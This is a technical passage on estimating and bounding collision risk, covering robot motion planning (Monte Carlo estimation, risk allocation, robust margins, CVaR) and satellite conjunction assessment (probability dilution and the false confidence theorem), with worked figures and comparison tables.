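The errors are already large at ordinary spacings. On one test map with about 100 waypoints, Janson and colleagues planned paths with a true risk of 1.0%. Adding the waypoints' risks gave an estimate of 22.7% on average, and treating them as independent gave 20.4%. A more refined formula, which uses each waypoint's risk given survival at the one before, gave 2.0%. On another map, this formula gave 0.59% when the true risk was 0.66%, so it can also underestimate the risk.

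A risk estimate that is 20 times too high may not push the robot much farther from the edge, because a Gaussian has thin tails. In the example with 50 waypoints, a planner that adds risks has to limit the risk at each waypoint to 0.02%, which moves the robot from 1.16 m to 1.77 m from the edge. The extra 61 cm matters little on open ground but can close a route through a narrow passage. On one of the maps, limits between 1% and 20% lead to three different routes around the obstacles, so an inflated estimate can make the robot take a longer route.

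### Estimating path risk by simulation

Janson and colleagues use a *Monte Carlo* estimate instead of these formulas. They simulate the whole journey many times with random errors, including the controller's corrections, and calculate the share of runs that end in a collision. The simulation automatically reproduces the dependence between waypoints and can check for collisions at any spacing.

Collisions are rare, so estimating their probability takes many runs. With m runs and a true risk p, the typical relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(mp). Measuring a 1% risk to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 runs for each path, and a planner has to assess many paths.

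Janson and colleagues reduce the number of simulated runs needed with two statistical techniques. In *importance sampling*, the simulation shifts the random errors towards the obstacles so that many runs collide. It then weights each collision by the ratio of its probability under the real errors to its probability under the altered ones. The second technique, a *control variate*, uses the additive formula to calculate exactly how many times, on average, a run should cross the boundaries of nearby obstacles. If the simulated runs contain more crossings than that, they probably contain too many collisions as well, so the planner lowers its estimate. The correlation between crossings and collisions was about 0.8, which alone removes 64% of the variance. The additive formula is useful here because it helps distinguish dangerous runs from harmless ones, even though it estimates the size of the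 risk badly.

The planner enlarges every obstacle by the same amount, finds the best route, estimates its risk, and adjusts the enlargement until the risk matches the limit. Across five kinds of test problem, a complete search used an average of about 1,700 to 3,000 simulated runs and took roughly 5–10 seconds, not counting preparation that the computer can do in advance. Plain simulation would need more runs than that to check a single path.

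*Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (Schmerling and Pavone, 2016) extended the method to an aircraft model with nonlinear dynamics. It estimated a collision risk of 0.4% in one to two seconds, using fewer than 500 runs. Plain simulation would have produced about two collisions in that many runs. A Monte Carlo estimate may be too low or too high, but unlike the additive and independent formulas, it comes with a standard error, so the planner can add a suitable allowance.

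### Spending risk where it helps

A planner that adds up the risks of its steps can still improve how it divides the total allowed risk among them. An even split gives a step on open ground the same allowance as a step beside the drop. *Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ayton and Levine, 2016), a tutorial for students at MIT, uses the example of a racing car that should take most of its risk at the corner, where cutting close saves time.

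The algorithm they teach comes from a 2008 paper by Ono and Williams, also called *Iterative Risk Allocation*. It works as follows:

1. Give every constraint an equal share of the total risk bound Δ.
2. Convert each share into a margin, and find the cheapest plan that respects all the margins.
3. Work out how much risk the plan takes at each constraint. A constraint is *active* if the plan runs right up to its margin, and *inactive* if the plan uses less risk than its share.
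4. Shrink the share of each inactive constraint part of the way towards the risk that the plan uses there.
5. Divide the risk this frees equally among the active constraints, and go back to step 2.

The algorithm stops when the cost no longer improves, or when the constraints are all active or all inactive.

Suppose the robot passes five points, only one of them near the drop, with a total limit of 1%. Each point starts with 0.2%, which keeps the robot 1.44 m from the edge. If step 4 halves the four unused shares each round, the share for the point near the drop rises to 0.6%, then 0.8%, then 0.9%. The required distance falls to 1.26 m, 1.20 m and 1.18 m. It approaches 1.16 m, the distance the robot would need if that point were the only danger.

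No round can make the plan worse, because step 4 leaves the current plan within every margin and step 5 only adds to the plans available. Ono and Williams prove that choosing the best shares is a convex problem if the system is linear, the errors are Gaussian, the cost is convex and Δ is at most 50%, so every local optimum is also a global one. Their algorithm may still stop before it reaches the best plan, because it also stops when every constraint is active. They note in *Two-stage Optimization Approach to Robust Model Predictive Control* (Ono and Williams, 2008) that the problem is no longer convex outside these conditions.

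A comparison of the algorithm with two older methods used 237 random problems. The task was to keep a randomly disturbed object between two boundaries for ten steps, with as little control effort as possible and at most a 5% chance of failure.

| Method | Average cost | Achieved risk | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative Risk Allocation | 0.091 | 3.8% | 0.33 s |
| Particle control | 0.096 | 2.8% | 212 s |
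| Ellipsoidal relaxation | 0.350 | below 0.001% | 0.05 s |

A standard subgradient method for choosing the shares took 26 seconds and reached a cost of 0.098, so the new algorithm's lack of a guarantee did little harm to its performance here.

*Ellipsoidal relaxation* treats all the random errors in a plan as a single point in a space of many dimensions. It requires the plan to work for every point in an ellipsoid around the mean that contains 95% of the probability. This is safe but much more cautious than necessary, because most of the points outside would be harmless too. With ten independent errors, the ellipsoid reaches 4.28 standard deviations in every direction. A Gaussian variable falls that far to one side about once in 100,000 times, which agrees with the tiny risk in the table. The plans cost almost four times as much as those from Iterative Risk Allocation.

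*Particle control* replaces the belief with a sample of possible outcomes, called particles, and looks for the best plan under which at most a share Δ of them fail. It works for beliefs of any shape, but choosing which particles may fail makes the search slow. With a finite sample, it also doesn't guarantee that the true risk of failure is at most Δ. *A Probabilistic Particle-Control Approximation of Chance-Constrained Stochastic Predictive Control* (Blackmore, Ono and colleagues, 2010) plans a change of altitude for a simulated Boeing 747 in heavy turbulence, with the risk of failure limited to 10%. With 200 particles, the true risk averaged 10.7% over 40 plans. The planner fits each plan to the particles it drew, so new turbulence can cause failure more often than the sample did.

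The *scenario method*, tested for comparison, requires the plan to work for every case in a larger sample. A sample of 1,439 cases was enough to guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that the risk of failure stayed within the 10% limit. The resulting plans had a true risk almost 200 times lower than the limit and used about 12% more fuel.

A small sample can also miss a rare danger. In another of their simulations, a car's brakes have a 0.1% chance of failing each second, and the probability of hitting a wall must stay below one in a million. In a typical run, none of 100 ordinary particles included a brake failure, so the planner produced a fast plan with a true risk of about 0.5%, 5,000 times the limit. When Blackmore and colleagues sampled brake failures far more often and reduced the weights of those particles to compensate, the same number of particles produced a slower plan with a true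 risk of about one in a million.

### Distrusting the shape of the belief

All the distances so far, except those based on samples, assume that the error is Gaussian. A more cautious planner might assume only the mean and the standard deviation σ, and require the risk to stay within Δ for every distribution that has them. This is a *distributionally robust* chance constraint.

The margin it needs follows from a short argument. Suppose a fraction p of outcomes lies at least a distance c below the mean. To balance them, the other outcomes must lie on average at least cp/(1 − p) above it. The variance is then at least

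p × c² + (1 − p) × (cp/(1 − p))² = c² × p/(1 − p)

Since the variance is σ², c can be at most σ√((1 − p)/p). For p = 1% that is √99, or 9.95 standard deviations (compared with 2.33 for a Gaussian), so the robot would have to stop 4.97 m from the drop.

No smaller margin would be enough, because one distribution reaches the bound exactly. In that distribution, the robot stops 5 cm short of where it expected in 99% of cases and overshoots by 4.97 m in the other 1%. Such errors are plausible, since a robot that navigates by landmarks might be very accurate when it recognises the right one but metres off when it mistakes one doorway for another.

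A planner can often rule out some distribution shapes. If the distribution is symmetric about the mean, the chance of a large error in one direction is half the chance of a large error in either direction. If it also has a single peak, Gauss's inequality reduces the margin further.

| What the planner assumes, with Δ = 1% | Standard deviations | Distance from the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.33 | 1.16 m |
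| Symmetric with a single peak | 4.71 | 2.36 m |
| Symmetric | 7.07 | 3.54 m |
| Mean and variance only | 9.95 | 4.97 m |

The gap widens as the limit gets stricter. At 0.1%, the Gaussian margin is 3.09 standard deviations and the distribution-free margin is 31.6.

Wrongly assuming a Gaussian distribution can understate the risk. If the mean and variance are right but the shape is unknown, a robot that stops 1.16 m from the edge could face a risk as high as 15.6%. The distribution-free margin protects against a wrong shape, but it still relies on the variance. If the error's true standard deviation were 0.7 m instead of 0.5 m, the risk at 4.97 m could be as high as 1.9%.

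### Later observations and other people

A planner can compute every probability correctly and still be too cautious if it doesn't account for what the robot will learn on the way. On the possibly icy floor, a planner that left out the ice warning would calculate only the 3.6% risk of driving on regardless, and under a 3% limit it would rule out the trip.

Moving people make excess caution much worse. Suppose a robot predicts that a pedestrian will keep walking at the same velocity, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s. Five seconds ahead, the standard deviation of the pedestrian's position is 1.5 m, and a 1% margin extends 3.5 m to either side. At that size, the margins around a few pedestrians are enough to rule out a whole room, even though the robot will see each pedestrian many more times before it gets near.

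Trautman and Krause (2010) named the result the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the robot's surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

Reducing the uncertainty helps only in sparse crowds. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that a robot could still freeze even if it knew exactly where each person would walk if the robot weren't there. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, so a planner that treats their paths as fixed finds no way through, although in practice people make room. In one cafeteria run, such a planner steered the robot into a wall while moving it out of people's way. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise attributes freezing to both growing uncertainty and the lack of a model of cooperation.

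The second cause is a fault in the belief itself, which no choice of margin can correct. If people step aside for an oncoming robot in 995 of 1,000 encounters, going forward carries a risk of at most 0.5%, but a planner that ignores their reactions may estimate it at near 100%. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, uses one distribution over the paths of the robot and everyone around it, and gives a lower probability to combinations in which any two paths come close together. In 488 runs through a university cafeteria, extra caution about people's movements made the robot more dangerous, and a planner without this model behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version with it.

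The successful planner followed the most probable joint path and had no limit Δ, so the trial supports the prediction model but provides little evidence about chance constraints. The model can also underestimate risk. If it predicted that people would step aside in 995 of 1,000 encounters and they did so in only 950, the robot would take ten times the risk it had computed.

*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) deals with the first cause, future observations. A plan that assumes no observations is safe but slow. Planners commonly assume instead that the robot will receive the most likely observations. This makes the plan faster but is optimistic, because surprising observations are often the dangerous ones.

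Huang and colleagues combine two assumptions about future observations. Before each step, the vehicle checks that it could take the step and then brake to a halt without exceeding its remaining risk budget, assuming it receives no new observations. Its plans for later steps must also fit the budget, but for these it can assume the most likely observations, because it will plan again before carrying them out. After each step, it subtracts the risk of the step and of the possible emergency stop from the budget. If it finds no acceptable plan, it brakes. Huang and colleagues prove that the total risk stays within the budget, so the optimistic assumption can affect only how well the vehicle drives.

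The simulation covered 1,000 encounters between a bus-sized vehicle and another turning left across its path, with the probability of failure limited to 1% for the whole manoeuvre.

| Planner | Collision rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No observations assumed, no replanning | 0.7% | 24.68 |
| No observations assumed, with replanning | 0.1% | 24.18 |
| Most likely observations assumed | 1.5% | 23.87 |
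| Risk budget | 1.0% | 24.02 |

The budget planner used its whole risk budget and did slightly better than the cautious planners. The optimistic planner had 15 collisions where the limit allowed 10. A planner that met the limit exactly would have at least that many about 8% of the time. The optimistic planner's computed risk also exceeded the budget in some runs, which is stronger evidence against it. In a harder simulation with three lorries and a risk limit of one in a million, the budget planner's cost was 9.6% lower than that of the cautious planner with replanning. No planner had a collision in 1,000 trials, but that is too few trials to test such a strict limit.

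In the proof, a stationary vehicle counts as safe even if another one drives into it. The method also predicts what other drivers will do as if the vehicle's own movements didn't affect them, so it doesn't address the second cause of freezing. A vehicle that has used up its risk budget may have to wait until everyone else has gone.

### Limiting how bad the worst cases are

Unlike a chance constraint, a limit on CVaR takes account of how bad the failures are. Let L be the distance by which the robot ends up beyond the edge, so that L is negative when the robot is on solid ground. To find the CVaR for the worst 1%, rank all the outcomes by L and average the worst 1% of them. A CVaR limit requires

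CVaR(L) ≤ 0

so that, even within the worst 1%, the robot is on average no further than the edge.

Any plan that meets this limit also meets a 1% chance constraint. If the robot went over the edge in more than 1% of cases, every outcome in the worst 1% would have L above 0. Their average L would then be above 0 too, which would break the limit. Enwerem and colleagues prove the same result by comparing CVaR with the mildest outcome in the worst fraction, which is never worse than that fraction's average.

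A plan can satisfy the chance constraint and still violate the CVaR limit. Suppose a robot goes over the edge in 0.5% of cases and stops 0.5 m short of it in the next worst 0.5%. Its plan satisfies the 1% chance constraint however far it overshoots. If it overshoots by 0.1 m, the average of the worst 1% is 0.2 m on the safe side, and the plan also meets the CVaR limit. If it overshoots by 10 m, the average is 4.75 m past the edge, and the plan violates the limit.

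A CVaR constraint makes the robot stop 1.33 m from the edge instead of 1.16 m, because the worst 1% of a Gaussian lies on average 2.67 standard deviations below the mean. The robot's chance of falling is then 0.38%. For a Gaussian with a known spread, an ordinary chance constraint set at 0.38% would give the same result. CVaR makes a real difference when plans differ in the shape of their worst outcomes. For a planner that uses only the mean and variance, CVaR requires no extra distance, because the bound of 9.95 standard deviations also applies to the average of the worst 1%.

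CVaR also needs a scale for severity. A chance constraint depends only on whether an outcome is a failure, but CVaR is an average, so it changes if a designer decides that a newton of excess force counts for more than a millimetre of lost clearance. The robot-arm controller of Enwerem and colleagues uses the smallest of one clearance margin and two force margins at the worst moment of each path, so it ignores how long a violation lasts. Calculating CVaR from the simulated paths takes almost no time, but simulating them is slow. Each time the controller plans, it simulates 64 candidate movements under 16 possible values of the unknown. This takes about 1.2 seconds, 24 times as long as the step it is planning for.

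### Which approximations err on the safe side

In this table, an approximation "errs on the safe side" if it cannot make a plan look safer than it is, provided the rest of the model is correct.

| Approximation | Direction of error |
|---|---|
| Adding the risks at waypoints | Safe at the waypoints, but can miss collisions between them |
| Treating waypoints as independent | Safe if failures tend to coincide, unsafe if they tend to exclude each other |
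| Ellipsoidal relaxation | Safe |
| Scenario method | Safe with a stated confidence |
| Particle control | Either |
| Monte Carlo estimate | Either, by an amount the planner can estimate |
| Gaussian belief | Unsafe if large errors are more common than a Gaussian implies |
| Margin for every distribution with the same mean and variance | Safe |
| Fixed plan that assumes no future observations | Safe |
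| Assuming the most likely observations | Unsafe |
| Ignoring people's reactions to the robot | Usually too cautious, but unsafe if the robot's movements make people act dangerously |
| CVaR limit in place of a chance constraint | Safe |

Combining several safe approximations can make a planner too cautious to be useful. If it divides a 1% limit evenly among 50 waypoints and also allows for every distribution with the same mean and variance, it must keep a margin of 70.7 standard deviations at each waypoint. The robot would have to stay 35.4 m from the drop, when 1.16 m would be enough if its error were Gaussian and the same at every waypoint.

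A safe approximation also does not reliably make up for an unsafe one. Dividing the limit evenly under a Gaussian belief keeps the robot 1.77 m away, but if the belief's mean and variance are right and its shape is not Gaussian, the risk at a single waypoint could still be as high as 7.4%.

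## Satellite collision warnings: how a belief can understate danger

A planner can use a belief with the right mean, variance and shape, calculate the probability of failure exactly, and still get a low number mainly because its data are poor. Satellite operators face this problem when they decide whether to move a satellite to avoid another object.

### From tracking data to a collision probability

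Operators call a predicted close approach a *conjunction*. They use radar and other measurements to predict the relative position of the two objects at their closest approach, with a covariance matrix for the error. The objects usually pass each other so fast that their relative path is almost straight, which means only the plane perpendicular to that path matters. The *collision probability* is the share of the Gaussian belief that falls inside a disc of radius R in this plane, where R is the combined radius of the two objects.

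Let D be the estimated miss distance and S the standard deviation of the position error, taken to be the same in every direction. The probability is highest for a head-on estimate, D = 0, because the disc then covers the densest part of the belief. Adding up the density over thin rings of radius r gives

∫₀ᴿ (r/S²) exp(−r²/2S²) dr = 1 − exp(−R²/2S²)

If S is ten times R, this maximum is 0.5%, so the operator is always at least 99.5% confident of safety, even when the objects are on a collision course. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, point out that ratios above ten are typical, because satellites are metres across and tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres.

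When R is small compared with S, the collision probability for other estimates is roughly

P ≈ (R²/2S²) × exp(−D²/2S²)

As S grows, the second factor rises towards 1, because a large error makes the estimated gap less reassuring. The first factor falls towards zero, because the belief spreads over a larger area. The product peaks at S = D/√2, and engineers call the decline beyond the peak *probability dilution*. For a combined radius of 10 m and an estimated miss of 200 m, the figures are:

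| Position error S | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.0007% |
| 100 m | 0.068% |
| 141 m | 0.092% |
| 500 m | 0.018% |
| 1,000 m | 0.005% |

Many operators move a satellite when the probability of a collision exceeds 0.01%. Under that rule, they would not move this one whether the error was 50 m or 1,000 m. With the 50 m error, the data show that the object will pass at a safe distance, but with the 1,000 m error, they hardly show where it will pass.

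An encounter usually moves up this table as tracking improves, so the probability rises and then falls sharply. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, cite the asteroid 2024 YR4 as a recent example of dilution. They also describe an approach between the satellites TIMED and Cosmos 2221 where the probability kept rising until the last moment, even though the satellites missed each other.

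### Ignorance and real variation

Balch and colleagues explain the oddity with the example of a faulty thruster. Suppose two satellites are certain to collide, and the operator can only push one of them by a random amount in a random direction. If the resulting shift in its path has a standard deviation of 100 m in each direction and R is 10 m, the probability of collision drops to 0.5%. A more erratic thruster would lower it further.

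Now suppose that the thruster never fires and the 100 m is the tracking error. The calculation again gives at most 0.5%, but the satellites are certain to collide. In the first case the spread describes real variation in where the satellite goes (*aleatory* uncertainty), while in the second it describes the operator's ignorance (*epistemic* uncertainty), which has no effect on the satellite's path.

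Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, compare this with two cars in a large car park. If someone reports that the cars are at opposite ends, the cars are not side by side. If we know only that both are somewhere in the car park, they are still unlikely to be side by side, but only because most pairs of cars in a large car park are not next to each other.

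Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity?*, argue that dilution is not a paradox. Once the orbits are fixed, the true collision probability is either 0 or 1, and the computed probability is an estimate that approaches the true value as the data improve. However, they show that this estimate is biased towards understating the danger, because measurement errors tend to increase the apparent miss distance. With an error of 100 m in each direction, a direct hit looks on average like a miss by 125 m.

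### How many collisions a threshold catches

Balch and colleagues calculated how often an operator would recognise a real head-on collision. They used a warning threshold of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.044%, reported for NASA's Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis (CARA) team.

In a head-on collision the true miss distance is zero, so D comes entirely from tracking error. The chance that D exceeds some distance d is exp(−d²/2S²), which makes exp(−D²/2S²) equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. By the formula for P, the operator gets a warning at threshold T when this quantity exceeds 2TS²/R². The chance of a warning is therefore

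1 − 2T × S²/R²

or zero if this is negative. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, use the same formula, which Sweetser and colleagues published in 2020. It reproduces the results of Balch and colleagues for the higher threshold and extends them to the lower one.

| S/R | Highest possible collision probability | Head-on collisions flagged at 0.044% | Flagged at 0.01% |
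|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50% | 91.2% | 98% |
| 20 | 0.12% | 64.8% | 92% |
| 50 | 0.02% | none | 50% |
| 100 | 0.005% | none | none |

At the higher threshold, detection stops altogether once the ratio reaches about 33.7. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 m, the operator cannot get a warning until the error falls below about 170 m.

Carpenter and colleagues simulated 10,000 predictions of a direct hit, with an error of 100 m and a combined radius of 10 m. In 2% of them, the calculated collision probability was below the threshold of 0.01%, as the formula implies. Anyone who took the threshold to be the chance of dismissing a real collision would underestimate that chance by a factor of 200.

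Morris and colleagues averaged the chance of detection over the encounters of three spacecraft from 2021 to 2024, assuming a threshold of 0.01% and a decision one day ahead. The average was 71% for Terra, 70% for NOAA 20 and 39% for the Fermi space telescope. These figures come from recorded tracking errors and can't be checked against actual collisions, because collisions between tracked objects are too rare.

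### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues prove that something similar is true of almost any belief about a continuous quantity. Let θ be its true value, which is fixed but unknown. Each possible set of data produces a belief whose density has a finite peak. Choose any level of belief 1 − α and any probability p, both short of 100%. The *false confidence theorem* states that there is then a set A that does not contain θ, for which

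P( belief in A ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ p

The outer probability covers all the data that θ might have produced. In other words, there is always some false statement that the data will almost always appear to support. The proof is short:

1. Choose a number η so large that, with probability at least p, the peak of the belief is no higher than η.
2. Draw a region B around θ with volume α/η.
3. The belief in B is at most the height of the peak times the volume of B. Whenever the peak is no higher than η, this is at most η × α/η = α.
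4. Let A be everything outside B. The statement that the value lies in A is false, and because probabilities sum to 1, it receives a belief of at least 1 − α whenever B receives at most α.

For the satellites, the false statement is that the objects will miss each other. The peak density is 1/(2πS²) and the area of the disc is πR², so their product is R²/(2S²), or 0.5% when S is ten times R.

The theorem guarantees only that some such statement exists, and that statement may not matter to anyone. If a robot is 3.217 m along a corridor and its position error is 0.5 m, the robot will always be at least 99.8% sure that it is not between 3.216 m and 3.218 m. This false confidence does no harm. Balch and colleagues accept that one has to check in each application whether the affected statement matters. The theorem does not cover a belief over a short list of possibilities, such as three floors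 of a building.

The theorem also doesn't show that beliefs give the wrong frequencies. Before a fair draw with 1,000 tickets, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, including the one that will win. The proof doesn't depend on where a belief came from, so it covers beliefs that are right on average as well as those that are not. It therefore only weakly supports the paper's broader verdict on such probabilities, that "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong". A footnote softens this verdict by allowing that a belief based on known frequencies might count as real variation.

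### Moving unless the data rule out a collision

Balch and colleagues propose that an operator act unless the data rule out a collision. The operator draws an ellipsoid around each object's estimated position, sized so that it would contain the true position in a fraction 1 − α of repeated trackings. If the ellipsoids overlap after allowing for the objects' size, the operator moves the satellite or gathers more data to shrink the ellipsoids.

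If two objects are going to collide but their ellipsoids do not overlap, at least one ellipsoid does not contain its object. By the union bound, this happens at most 2α of the time, where α is the probability that a given ellipsoid does not contain its object. With ellipsoids of four standard deviations, the operator would fail to act on at most 0.227% of real collisions, however poor the tracking, provided the errors are Gaussian and the covariances are correct.

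Elkantassi and Davison take a similar approach with a statistical test. It starts from the assumption that a collision will happen and drops this assumption only if the estimated miss distance would then be surprisingly large. In the simplified version that Morris and colleagues describe, the assumed collision is a direct hit, and the chance of an estimate at least as far away as D is the *p-value*

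p = exp(−D²/2S²)

This is the second factor in the collision probability formula, so the test leaves out the factor that causes dilution. An operator who moves whenever p exceeds 1% fails to move for 1% of direct hits, whatever the value of S.

Both rules require many more manoeuvres than the usual threshold. Hejduk, Snow and Newman applied an overlap rule with 95% ellipses to about 11,000 encounters of twelve NASA spacecraft. The rule required 335 manoeuvres one day before closest approach, compared with 33 under the usual threshold, and 378 three days before, compared with 59. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, used ellipses of three standard deviations and more recent data. For spacecraft at 350–500 km, they counted 247 overlaps a year per spacecraft one day ahead, compared with 8 ordinary warnings.

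The test produces fewer warnings if the operator accepts more missed collisions. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues, 2025) applied another version of it to about 76,000 NASA records from around 12 hours before closest approach. The collision probability reached 0.01% in 315 of them, while the p-value reached 0.01% in 11,576. Raising the p-value threshold to 10% still left 5,246 warnings, about 17 times as many as the 315 based on collision probability. For small objects, the paper's p-value is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds D/S, so it falls below 10% when D is more than 1.28 times S. Tracking error alone makes D that large in about 44% of direct hits. The 10% threshold would therefore give a warning for only about 56% of direct hits, which is less than the averages for Terra and NOAA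 20 under the usual rule.

### Confidence distributions

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, replied that a differently constructed distribution over miss distances can avoid the problem. With their *confidence distribution*, intervals with a stated confidence of 90% contain the true distance in 90% of repeated cases. The confidence in a collision is the chance of getting an estimate at least as large as the observed one if the true distance were exactly R. When R is small compared with S, this is almost the same as the p-value above.

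In one simulation, two satellites with a combined radius of 2.00 passed at a distance of 1.99, so they only just collided. As the noise increased, the ordinary belief assigned more and more confidence to a miss. The confidence distribution assigned a miss about 50% confidence on average, and more than 95% in only 5% of the simulated data sets. With an estimated distance of 5.00 and an error of 2.50, the confidence distribution assigned 22% confidence to a collision, while the ordinary belief assigned just under 5%.

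With very poor data, the confidence in a collision averages about 50% even if the objects are far apart, so the 22% does not mean that 22% of such encounters end in a collision. Carpenter and colleagues warn against the same misreading of p-values, which are often 10–50% several days before an encounter.

Martin, Balch and Ferson responded in 2021 that the false confidence theorem applies to confidence distributions too. In *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution*, Lee and Lee (2023) point out that the confidence distribution for the distance between satellites can place positive confidence on exactly zero, so its density has no finite peak there and the theorem's proof does not apply. When a collision is coming, the false statement that matters, "there will be no collision", receives 95% confidence at most 5% of the time. Other false statements can still receive full confidence, such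 as "the distance is not exactly 1 m" when the true distance is 1 m.

They therefore treat dilution and false confidence as separate faults. Dilution means that the probability of a collision falls to zero as the data get worse. False confidence means that some false statement often receives strong support, whether or not anyone is interested in that statement.

Martin and colleagues also recommended *belief functions* that guard against every false statement at once. Lee and Lee prove that, with these functions, some interval around the true value will almost always receive no belief. If two satellites will just touch, the belief in a collision is zero half the time. This is a good reason not to use such a belief alone as an alarm, but it does not count against the ellipsoid rule, under which the operator acts whenever a collision remains plausible, even if nothing positively supports it.

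### What a correct prior guarantees

A Bayesian can defend the ordinary collision probability because it follows from Bayes' rule with a flat *prior*, which treats every passing point in the plane as equally likely before any tracking. If real encounters are spread evenly in this way, the computed probabilities match collision frequencies on average.

Suppose objects pass at points scattered evenly over a disc of radius 10 km around a satellite, and R is 10 m. One encounter in a million is then a collision, so a billion encounters include 1,000 collisions. The table compares a collision-probability threshold of 0.01% with a p-value threshold of 2%. The p-value threshold catches 98% of collisions, however large the error is.

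| Position error | Warnings by collision probability | Collisions caught | Warnings by p-value | Collisions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.8 million | 980 | 0.8 million | 980 |
| 400 m | 3.6 million | 680 | 12.5 million | 980 |
| 1,000 m | none | none | 78 million | 980 |

The beliefs are correct on average in every row. With an error of 1,000 m, an operator who follows the collision probability dismisses every encounter and so misses every collision. One in a million of the dismissed encounters ends in a collision, as the beliefs imply. Balch and colleagues measure the share of collisions that the operator catches, while the Bayesian measures the share of dismissed encounters that end in a collision.

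With this prior, manoeuvring in the encounters with the highest collision probabilities also prevents the most collisions for a given number of manoeuvres. In a test on 19,317 recorded encounters, Carpenter and colleagues found that p-values separated hits from misses better than collision probabilities did. But they created the misses by moving the recorded positions towards a collision, so their result may not hold for evenly scattered misses.

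The flat prior is open to question. Elkantassi and Davison observe that on an infinite plane it puts the other object infinitely far away. Carpenter and colleagues limited the prior to the region that operators screen for close approaches, and found that this usually makes little difference. Morris and colleagues stress that having no reason to favour one passing point does not make all points equally frequent. They compared collision probabilities added up over several years with a separate model of debris density. The two methods agreed for NOAA 20, but for ICESat-2 the summed probabilities implied a much higher risk than the debris model did, so at least one of the methods must be wrong.

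One could estimate the prior from past encounters instead. Carpenter and colleagues tried this and got surprisingly small typical miss distances, which they suspect came from numerical problems. Morris and colleagues got a poor fit with Hubble data. The chance of a collision depends on passes within a few metres, and there are almost no data on those.

### NASA's practice

NASA's CARA team presumes that objects will miss each other and acts only when the collision probability exceeds 0.01%. Hejduk, Snow and Newman label a low probability caused by poor data "No Conclusion", but recommend treating it like any other low value. They argue that manoeuvres interrupt missions and can go wrong, so an operator needs positive evidence of danger before making one. Hejduk and Snow add that poor data make it hard to design a manoeuvre that will make the satellite safer.

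They also note that about 92% of the objects in low orbit that could disable a satellite are too small to track, so operators already accept most of the risk. This argument is weaker, because being unable to avoid untracked objects doesn't justify accepting the risk from objects that operators can avoid. The number of extra manoeuvres is a much better reason to accept that risk.

Hejduk and Snow counted how often dilution might change a decision. For each encounter, they kept the estimated miss distance fixed and reduced the error until the collision probability peaked. They then counted the encounters where the peak exceeded 0.01% but the computed probability did not. At 600–800 km, there was about one such case per spacecraft per year, the same rate as ordinary warnings. At 350–500 km, there were about half as many such cases as ordinary warnings.

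Using the peak as the warning figure would therefore be practical but would only partly solve the problem. The peak is about 0.37 × R²/D², so with a combined radius of 10 m it exceeds 0.01% only if the estimated miss distance is less than about 607 m. With an error of 1,000 m, the estimate falls below that distance in only 17% of direct hits.

### When more uncertainty lowers the computed risk

The robot at the drop does not have this problem, because its failure set is everything beyond the edge. If it plans to stop 1.0 m short, its risk rises towards 50% as its position error grows. Suppose instead that the robot can cross, but must not stop in, a strip from 1.0 m to 1.2 m beyond its planned stopping place.

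| Position error | Risk of going over the drop | Risk of stopping in the strip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| 1 m | 16% | 4.4% |
| 5 m | 42% | 1.6% |
| 50 m | 49% | 0.16% |

A 1% limit forbids the robot from stopping near the strip when the error is 0.5 m but allows it when the error is 50 m. Balch and colleagues trace dilution to the failure set being bounded, and the effect is strongest when the set is small compared with the uncertainty. It can also occur when an agent spreads its belief over many narrow hypotheses about what counts as harm. Margins based on past prediction errors would not remove dilution, because the size of the error is already correct in these examples.

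The figure of 0.16% may be accurate. If the robot's errors really have a standard deviation of 50 m, it will stop in the strip about once in 600 runs. But if a quick look would reduce the error to 0.1 m, the robot could avoid the strip almost every time. The chance constraint gives it no reason to look, because the plan already meets the limit.

A designer can deal with this by requiring good enough data before a low probability counts as evidence of safety. By the detection formula, an operator who wants to miss at most a share m of head-on collisions needs

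S ≤ R × √(m/2T)

For a 1% miss rate and a threshold of 0.01%, the error must be at most 7.1 times the combined radius, or 71 m for a combined radius of 10 m. If the error is larger, the operator needs better tracking or a different rule for deciding whether to move. This limit is unnecessary when the spread comes from real variation, as with the faulty thruster, because a wider spread then does make a collision less likely.

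## Correcting beliefs with observed errors

In the satellite examples, the operator knew how large the tracking errors were, but in many planning problems their size is unknown. For instance, if a designer has tested a robot only on clean floors, the robot's belief may be far too narrow on dirty ones. The designer can use a record of past errors to detect this fault and, within limits, correct it.

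### Testing a belief against its record

A belief is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For every p, an event should happen on a fraction p of the occasions when the belief gives it probability p.

Suppose the robot at the drop has a true position error of 0.5 m, but its planner believes the error is 0.25 m. The planner then keeps only half the distance it needs from the drop.

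| Limit on the chance of a fall | Distance the planner keeps | Actual chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 m | 26% |
| 1% | 0.58 m | 12.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.77 m | 6.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.93 m | 3.1% |

With a 1% limit on falls, the robot falls 12 times as often as allowed. Cutting the limit by a factor of 1,000, from 10% to 0.01%, makes the robot only about eight times safer.

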